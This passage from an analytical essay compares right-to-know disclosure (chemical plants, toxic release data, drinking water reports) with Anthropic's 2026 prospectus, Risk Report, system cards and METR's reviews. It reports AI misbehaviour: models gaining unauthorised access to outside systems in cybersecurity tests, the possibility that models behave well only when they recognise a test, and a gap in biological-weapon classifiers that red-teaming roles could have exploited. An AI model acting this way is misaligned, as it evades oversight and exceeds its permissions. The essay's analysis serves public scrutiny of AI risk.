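EPA says the changes balance public access against plant security. EDGI's *RMP Public Comment May 2026* (2026) disputes that the agency has substantiated the security concern, and adds that removing the tool made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal. The security argument is strongest for the worst-case analyses, which would help an attacker find the plant where an attack would do the most damage, and weaker for accident histories. A map makes it easier to survey many plants at once, but a patient attacker could do the same by searching county by county, and the inconvenience may well put off more neighbours than attackers.

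### How investors reacted to the inventory

Congress had created the inventory for communities, but investors also paid attention to it. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied the first release of the data, in June 1989, with an event study, the method Gatzert and Heidinger later used for solvency reports. On the day the figures came out, companies in the inventory had statistically significant negative abnormal returns and lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value. Hamilton also found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company's toxic releases if its pollution figures were higher.

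The factories did not become dirtier on the day of the announcement, so the share prices presumably fell because investors now expected more lawsuits, clean-up costs or regulation. If so, information about harm to neighbours was also financially material. Managers who care about the share price then had a reason to pollute less, although the investors' reaction does not show whether they did.

Bui raises a statistical problem with studies of this kind. All the companies had the same event date, so any other news that day could have moved many of their shares together. Suppose a study covers 400 companies, and the abnormal return of each share typically varies by 2% from day to day. If the shares move independently, the standard error of the average is 2% ÷ √400, or 0.1%. An average fall of 0.3% is then three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an effect. But if the correlation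 between any two shares is just 0.05, the standard error rises to

0.1% × √(1 + 399 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46%,

and the same fall could easily be chance. When Bui corrected for the shared date in a sample of petroleum companies, the abnormal returns were not significant. Her result covers a single industry and so doesn't refute Hamilton's, but it is a reason to treat his significance test with caution.

### Why falling totals are weak evidence

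The toxic releases that companies reported to the inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. In 1996, EPA called the right-to-know programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. Releases were still falling in 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

The main objection is that releases might have fallen without the inventory. Nobody in the United States tracked toxic emissions before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. Companies also faced other environmental rules. A refinery might install equipment to meet the limits on volatile organic compounds, a group of ordinary air pollutants that includes benzene. Benzene is also on the inventory's list, so the refinery's toxic releases would fall even if nobody had looked at the inventory.

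Bui found evidence of this by-product effect at petroleum refineries. Their toxic air releases were closely correlated with their emissions of ordinary pollutants, and toxic pollution fell as refineries spent more on controlling ordinary pollutants. She concluded that the inventory may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. She thought the most probable mechanism was that state and local governments used its figures to regulate toxic releases more strictly. If so, the readers who mattered most were officials who could force companies to cut their releases.

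The figures themselves are also open to some doubt. Companies report their own releases, and when Bui was writing, EPA's quality checks covered only about 50 plants at a time. She describes the data as full of errors and notes that companies constantly revised them. Actual releases may therefore have fallen less than reported releases did.

EPA's current proposal relies on a similar inference. The agency cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 as evidence that the rules before 2024 were effective enough, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). This drop is also about 45%, and it too could have other causes, such as newer equipment or plant closures.

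### Water suppliers that had to report to households

Evidence from drinking water is stronger because researchers could compare suppliers under different disclosure rules. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report listing the contaminants they detected and any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every household, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

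Before the reports, these larger suppliers violated the standards about once every two years on average, according to Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. A reduction of 30% to 44% would mean one violation roughly every three to three and a half years.

The households were customers, so they had a contractual stake that the neighbours of a chemical plant lack, but they could hardly leave. A household that disliked its water could move to another town, which is expensive, or buy bottled water, which would barely reduce the supplier's income because people drink only a tiny share of the water they use. Bennear and Olmstead therefore considered market pressure an unlikely explanation. They also doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Suppliers more likely improved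 because they faced or expected complaints (Hirschman's "voice") than because they lost or feared losing customers ("exit"). The results fit this explanation, but Bennear and Olmstead did not test it directly.

A national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), complicates that conclusion. It used data on 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. It mainly compared suppliers serving more than 500 people, which had to publish their reports, with similar smaller suppliers, which only had to provide them on request. After 1998, yearly health violations per system fell by 0.023 among the larger suppliers and rose by about 0.016 among the smaller ones. The difference, 0.039, is about a third of the average of 0.119 violations among suppliers that had to publish. The effect lasted through the four years studied.

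Baker and colleagues found no consistent pattern of greater improvement where residents were wealthier, better educated or keener on environmental regulation. One would expect that pattern if complaints had driven the improvement. The researchers think it more likely that operators learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes. This also fits the finding that mailing the report to every household had no consistent extra effect, although it should have produced more complaints than a notice in the local paper.

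This evidence against voice is not conclusive. The figures on income, education and voting covered whole counties, so they may describe a supplier's customers poorly. When the researchers left out all suppliers with at least 10,000 customers and allowed for a more flexible effect of size, they could no longer detect the effect of publication. The larger suppliers, which also had to mail their reports, may therefore account for much of the improvement. A manager might also fix a fault because the next report will go to the whole town, even if nobody complained about the last one, and this would involve both learning and the expectation of voice.

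### How far the comparison with AI goes

A family living near a chlorine tank never agreed to the risk and cannot put pressure on the company by leaving. The same is true of a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attacker using an AI model. The Seveso III Directive gives the family a right to information because an accident could harm them, whether or not they buy anything from the plant, and that reason applies to the patient too. The water studies offer some hope that publication can improve a company's conduct even when the people at risk cannot leave. But water customers could point to a legal limit that their supplier had broken, and a complaint based on an AI developer's capability threshold would be harder to make.

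Frontier developers also face the conflict between openness and security that led to the American reading rooms. A detailed account of how a model could help someone attack a power grid would be useful to both defenders and attackers. If developers allowed only supervised access to such details, a limit like the reading rooms' ten sites a month could stop researchers from comparing companies.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to reaching the people at risk. A single plant's neighbours are few and local, and the plant can identify them by estimating how far a gas cloud would spread and listing the addresses within that distance. This is true even if Earthjustice is right that more than 175 million Americans are at risk in total. A frontier developer cannot make such a list, because someone in one country can use its model to harm people in another. A disease made with a model's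 help could affect almost everyone.

A developer could send everyone a notice, but would have little advice to put in it. People near a chlorine tank can shut their windows when the siren sounds, but nobody can give such specific advice about an engineered disease that might appear at an unknown time and place. General advice on preparing for emergencies would be the same whichever company had trained the model. Some people and organisations at risk from AI could act on a warning, however. A hospital's IT department can install a security update or keep backups offline if it learns in time that a new model is good at breaking into the software the hospital uses. To find such readers, a developer would need to know which software they run rather than where they live.

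## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, written for investors

A prospectus is for people who might invest in a company, unlike the safety notices written for a chemical plant's neighbours. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, published its first prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of the registration statement that American companies file on Form S-1 before they first sell shares to the public. Some of the prospectus's warnings concern harm to people who will never own a share. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the risk factors on its cover as matters to consider "before buying shares of our Class A common stock".

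### What American law requires, and for whom

The duty to publish risk factors comes from Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. A company must discuss the material factors that make investing in it speculative or risky, and explain how each risk affects the company or the shares on offer. A toy maker that warns that a toy might choke a child must therefore also describe the recall, lawsuits and lost sales that could follow.

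The US Supreme Court has also defined "material" from the investor's point of view. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), it held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude relative to the company's activity as a whole. These tests concern financial materiality to investors, and Item 105 does not add a test for the company's impact on anyone else.

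Only investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the main rule that keeps prospectuses accurate. People who bought the shares can claim damages if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitted one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company lied. The damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid. A patient who missed an operation because an attack made with Claude disabled her hospital's computers could not use Section 11, even if the risk factor on cyberattacks was false. If she had bought shares, she could claim only for the fall in their price.

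The SEC does not vouch for the contents either. The cover carries the standard statement that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. SEC staff do review a draft and, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, almost five months before the public filing.

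### Ninety-three pages of warnings

The filing runs to 335 pages, 93 of them risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, used 38 pages for its risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at about 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours. By contrast, an EU insurer will have to keep its explanation to policyholders to five pages.

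Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Section 11 encourages this, since investors can sue over a missing risk but are unlikely to sue over an unnecessary one. Not all the readers are professionals. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own money. Item 105 gives them some help by requiring a company with more than 15 pages of risk factors to provide a summary of no more than two pages.

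The best-known warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic writes that people inside the company, outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry have raised concerns about such risks. The blogger thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. The complaint has some merit, because readers learn that concerns exist but not whether the company's management shares them.

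Item 105 does not require Anthropic to quantify the danger. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who knew only that some people were concerned might well assume a much lower chance.

### Harm to others as a cost to the company

Anthropic warns that autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It adds, in words that Boston 25 News quotes, that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business". In this passage, the people harmed matter because their suffering would set off the backlash. They would presumably want to know what kinds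 of systems an AI agent might reach and how quickly anyone could stop it, but an investor can understand the threat to revenue without those details.

The prospectus treats misuse similarly. Nolan quotes Anthropic on the use of its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and on misuse in biology, which could do even greater harm. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports the company's warning that it cannot guarantee it will detect and prevent every harmful use, and that after an incident it could lose customers and revenue and face liabilities. These losses depend on somebody tracing the incident to Anthropic. If criminals used Claude to shut down a hospital and nobody found out which model had helped them, the company would lose nothing, even though the patients would be just as badly off.

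International Business Times UK reports that a third passage discusses bodily injury, property damage and the release of hazardous substances, all of which AI agents could cause, as possible sources of legal liability for Anthropic. The company also warns that people might see its models as manipulative, which could lead to litigation, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage whether or not the models had harmed anyone. This warning makes sense under a financial test, because a false scandal can cost shareholders as much as a true one. An impact test would give little weight to a false scandal but would fully count an injury that no one had detected.

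Anthropic was following Item 105 when it described harm in this way, so the wording is poor evidence that the company cares only about money. The risk factors also mention harm beyond the business. Nolan quotes a sentence in which Anthropic says that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that could "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". Still, a reader who wants to know how badly outsiders might be harmed has to infer it from the cost to the company, which can be a poor measure of that harm.

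### Who would pay the victims

An injured outsider would have to show that Anthropic was liable before getting compensation. Anthropic tells investors that the law on this is unsettled because many legal doctrines assume that a human made the decision. It also says that customers might sue over an agent's actions even if they configured or supervised the agent themselves. The outsider could face two companies that blame each other and have no access to the records of either.

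Anthropic writes in the summary of its risk factors that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In the full risk factor, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic goes further and says that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. It adds that it may be unable to insure some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

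Other evidence suggests that this is more than a legal precaution. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that insurers had refused the two companies comprehensive cover for AI risks. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits.

Victims might also claim against the business that was using the AI system, but its insurer may not pay either. American businesses usually insure themselves against injuries to outsiders with a commercial general liability policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers don't necessarily write a filed exclusion into every policy, and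 the article describes the rollout so far as limited. Still, somebody injured by an AI agent may have no insurer to claim against, unlike the cyclist in the earlier example, who had one and could look up its solvency ratio.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is worth $1,000 billion and has no insurance. Its product has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $5,000 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5,000 billion, or $5 billion a year. As with the fireworks maker, limited liability means the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Even if the courts made the company pay everything it could, the shareholders' expected loss would be 0.001 × $1,000 billion, or $1 billion a year. Outsiders would bear the other $4 billion.

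Now suppose the harm would be $200 billion. The company could pay for all of it, so the expected harm and the shareholders' expected loss are both $0.2 billion a year. But the two amounts match only if the victims can prove their case and receive the money. If the victims recovered a quarter of their losses, the shareholders' expected loss would be $0.05 billion a year.

| Harm, with a 0.1% chance each year | Expected harm a year | Shareholders' expected loss a year | Left with outsiders a year |
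|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 billion, full liability | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $200 billion, victims recover everything | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion, victims recover a quarter | $0.2 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.15 billion |

The difference affects how much the company is willing to spend on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of the $5,000 billion disaster. It reduces the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year, so it is worth the money to society. But it reduces the shareholders' expected losses by only $0.5 billion a year, so managers who worked purely for them would turn it down.

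The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or company is judgment proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell showed that such parties have too little reason to take care. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to bear. One common remedy is compulsory insurance, which would give an insurer its own reasons to check the company's precautions. That remedy is of limited use for a catastrophe if Anthropic is right that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one.

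The same limit affects disclosure. An investor in the invented company would lose the full value of her shares whether a disaster did $1,000 billion of harm or $5,000 billion, so she has no financial reason to ask which is more likely. Outsiders do, because their uncompensated loss would be zero in the smaller disaster (if the company paid in full) and $4,000 billion in the larger one.

The example leaves out several things. Shareholders can lose more than the damages. If customers left after a $200 billion disaster, the shares might lose $500 billion in value, which would give managers a stronger reason to be careful than liability alone. But victims could probably not collect the company's full market value, because much of it consists of hopes for future profits that the disaster might destroy. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains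 since* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. If it failed, its suppliers might well compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Many shareholders also own shares in other companies that a catastrophe would hurt. A pension fund with a broad portfolio might therefore want the AI company to spend more on safety than someone who owns shares only in that company would. But Item 105 concerns the company that issues the shares, and does not require it to estimate the damage to the rest of an investor's portfolio.

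As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. None of them would pay, so the possibility of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one security to another. It may be an excellent reason to oppose the development of the technology, but people have to make that decision as citizens or human beings, whether or not they have money to invest.

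### What happened to the offering

The warnings did not prevent strong demand. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It then sold the shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, counting existing shares. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, and the first trade on the Nasdaq exchange was at $111.50, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The shares ended that first day, 19 November, at just over $97. That was 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

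Investors may have thought the dangers were large but expected profits high enough to compensate them, or expected outsiders to bear most of the losses. Anthropic had also talked publicly about the risks of AI for years, so the prospectus may have contained little that was new to professional investors. The price combines all of these judgements with forecasts of revenue, so nobody can derive an estimate of the risk to humanity from it.

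Investors who do worry can easily sell their ordinary shares but have few other ways to influence the company. In Hirschman's terms, they have exit but little voice. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors.

This arrangement may help outsiders, because it also protects managers who want to spend more on safety than the shareholders would like. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep. But if the founders broke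 it, neither the shareholders nor the people at risk could vote them out.

### A second document for everyone else

Four days after the filing, the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University proposed that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on how its products could harm people other than its shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers only what shareholders could lose from AI.

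Chakravorti suggests starting from the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, which he assembled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries are drawn from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. The register ranks risks by severity, identifies who was harmed and assesses how ready the remedies are. Anyone could compare it with the prospectus and list what Anthropic had left out. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic.

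Chakravorti's most concrete suggestion is that a Public Risk Statement should have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. A nurses' union could use such information when negotiating how a hospital introduces Claude. Chakravorti thinks investors need it too, because productivity gains look larger when nobody counts the cost of checking.

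Chakravorti also bases an argument on Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the company's chosen public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware also requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they materially affect. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

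Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, factual information on the results and an assessment of success. The Delaware duty sounds as if it depends on whom the company materially affects, which could well include a patient or a nurse. But the law does not require a company to publish the statement, though a company can bind itself to do so. Anthropic has a public benefit report on its website, where outsiders can read about their own interests.

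The directors' duty to balance covers the interests of people affected by the company, but those people cannot sue to enforce it. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so the people affected depend on fairly wealthy shareholders to enforce the duty.

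Chakravorti's register would be an awkward basis for one company's report because it covers AI in general, and some of his examples have little to do with Anthropic. Amnesty International wrote about the Dutch case in 2021, before Anthropic had released a model, and the Kenyan workers he mentions labelled content for OpenAI's ChatGPT. A statement from Anthropic would need to separate harm its own models had caused from harm they might cause and from problems across the industry. The register also records harm people have already suffered, whereas the gravest risks of frontier AI have not yet happened. A statement based on the register alone would omit engineered disease and loss of control, which the prospectus at least mentions.

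### The case for relying on the prospectus

Anyone can read the prospectus for free on the SEC's website. Few outsiders will spend five hours reading the risk factors, but they may not need to, because intermediaries can report the contents to the public, as analysts do for investors. On the day of the filing, Mills reported Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. But intermediaries had to rely on what Anthropic chose to tell investors, and Item 105 gives the company no reason to add advice on how a hospital should protect itself.

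Legal liability is a stronger argument for the prospectus. The State of AI observes that for years Anthropic could warn about existential risk with little downside, since the warnings helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer. Risk factors are different because the company can be liable to investors for what it writes. Liability may also force companies to admit to incidents. In 2021, an American appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over reports that allegedly treated a security risk as hypothetical after the company had discovered the problem. Outsiders benefit from that pressure even though they cannot bring such a lawsuit. A Public Risk Statement with no comparable penalty might be easier to understand than a prospectus but less reliable.

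The threat of lawsuits also makes companies guarded. A warning that something "could" happen is hard to prove false. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This concern is realistic, since Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. What the companies knew will matter in such a case, and their own warnings are an obvious place to look for evidence. Lawyers would probably review a Public Risk Statement just as carefully, and might remove the plain admissions that would make it useful.

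Anthropic can also reply that it already publishes a good deal about safety for non-investors in its risk reports and system cards. If these give outsiders what they need, the prospectus can remain a document for shareholders, and Chakravorti's additional statement would largely duplicate those reports and cards.

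## AI developers' published risk reports and system cards

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document about the dangers of its models. A system card accompanies each new model. A Risk Report covers several models together, including unreleased ones, and rates the chance that they will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, sets the rules for Risk Reports. System cards and Risk Reports are free to read and concern harm to everyone, so they might fill the gap that Chakravorti found in the prospectus.

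Anthropic presents its risk reports and system cards as information for the public. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company hopes its reporting system will improve public awareness. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei listed reports and "long model cards" among the company's efforts to inform people about the risks of AI.

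The length of the August 2026 Risk Report suits a narrower audience. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it has 186 pages and praises Anthropic for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. If a page holds 450 words, which is a guess, someone reading at 240 words a minute would need almost six hours. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is shorter, with an appendix that begins on page 19. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting". But the report also covers democracy, prosperity and the sharing of AI's benefits, and only three pages deal with the technical problems of AI safety, so people who want to know how dangerous the models are have to turn to the Risk Report.

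### What "low" means

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rates four dangers. Two are that its models could help someone make known or new types of chemical or biological weapons. The third is that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage the consequences. The fourth is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model doing important work pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rates none of these dangers higher than "low". It gives no separate rating for attacks on computer systems, so a patient worried about her hospital's computers will not find a rating for that danger.

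The misalignment rating rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the current models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic knowing. To support this, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" based on its experience of earlier models and an assessment of the current models' behaviour, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience of training processes designed to cause trouble and an analysis of how it trained the current models.

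Whether all this adds up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose that "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" a 35% chance, each for a reader who started from even odds and saw only that piece of evidence. If the four pieces are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

(20/80) × (35/65) × (35/65) × (20/80) ≈ 0.018,

which is a chance of about 1.8%. But the pieces may share a weakness. If models behave well because they recognise a test, the good record of earlier models and the good assessment of current ones could both mislead, and the chance might stay close to 20%. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. A specialist can look for such dependence in the full text, but the word "low" gives no hint of it.

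The same word also combines an estimate with the company's confidence in it. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. That is a sensible reason to raise a rating, but someone who sees only the two ratings will probably assume that the models have become more dangerous.

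The system cards show how easily a one-word verdict can mislead readers. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 25 June because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". In the card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk as low and explains that its uncertainty has grown. Someone who read only the summaries would have seen the rating change from "low" to "very low" and back to "low" within a few months, although only the second change reflected a new judgement.

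Anthropic also uses thresholds, which can change. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons previously covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic writes that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better test of danger, and the Risk Report has a section on the change. But readers comparing "below the threshold" in two reports need to know that the threshold changed between them, just as policyholders comparing two solvency ratios would need to know if the definition of the capital requirement had changed.

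### Eleven months without biological filters

One finding in the August report shows how Anthropic gets from evidence to a rating. Anthropic runs its models with classifiers, which check conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and judge their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many had no screening that could have stopped even someone seeking a known type of weapon.

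The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find dangerous conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and potentially harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

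This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts and less so about the red-teaming ones. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. A careful attacker might also have hidden in red-teaming, where questions about biological weapons would have looked like part of the job. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

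It also matters how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. If there were ten, and the model had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that it missed at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Staff would not have read the ones it missed.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It has still raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", because the February assessment did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk and because the company now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found.

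### A customer, a researcher and a stranger

A pharmaceutical company that uses Claude learns that the gap did not affect the service it bought. It could ask Anthropic whether any other setting turns off logging, and it has enough money at stake to get an answer. It could also switch to another developer. But The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the customer would be leaving a developer with a known and repaired gap for one whose gaps are unknown. Market discipline works better for insurers because all of them, including the weak ones, have to publish a ratio. Where disclosure is voluntary, customers who react to bad news may punish the company that shared it.

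An outside researcher can do more, because the counts are detailed enough to work out what Anthropic's staff left unread and to show that Sonnet 5's error rate matters more than the 62 transcripts. Researchers at other developers can look for the same kind of flag in their own systems, and Anthropic writes that it disclosed the problem partly to prompt them to do so. None of these researchers can check the conclusion, because the transcripts are private.

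Someone with no link to Anthropic cannot use this finding to protect herself against an engineered disease, but she can use it to press for change. "Fifty thousand people had access for eleven months" is a far better basis for a letter to a legislator than "the risk is low". But she would probably have to learn about it from a journalist, and most press coverage led with the misalignment rating and the news, reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that the company had a more powerful model it did not intend to release. The biological gap was in the report's fourth section, and The Next Web was unusual in putting it first.

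### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic removes some passages before it publishes a Risk Report. In February it redacted an entire appendix, and in August it removed its account of an incident. The public learned of the incident's importance only because Anthropic also printed a review of the draft by its model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had asked the model to check whether the draft on misalignment misrepresented or concealed anything, and the model did so in 24 minutes with access to internal documents and Slack messages. The review ranks the missing incident among the most informative about how well the models are aligned, and suggests that Anthropic could have published a less specific version. It also describes one part of the draft as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. The review gave outsiders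 information they could not have got elsewhere, although a model is hardly an independent judge of the company that trained it.

Human reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have also seen more than the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, they had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, which relied in part on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A member of the public could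 have read the same section without noticing these weaknesses.

The August report shows more clearly what redaction can do. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

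The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate. But if the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true figure would have a 46% chance of being above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but not to a negligible level. This matters to outsiders because faster research leaves hospitals, software makers and regulators less time to prepare for the next model.

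METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published a longer assessment alongside the review. As thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. One argument for the redactions is that a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But the redactions also prevent people who doubt METR's conclusions from checking some of the findings behind them.

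### Evidence of danger or an argument for safety

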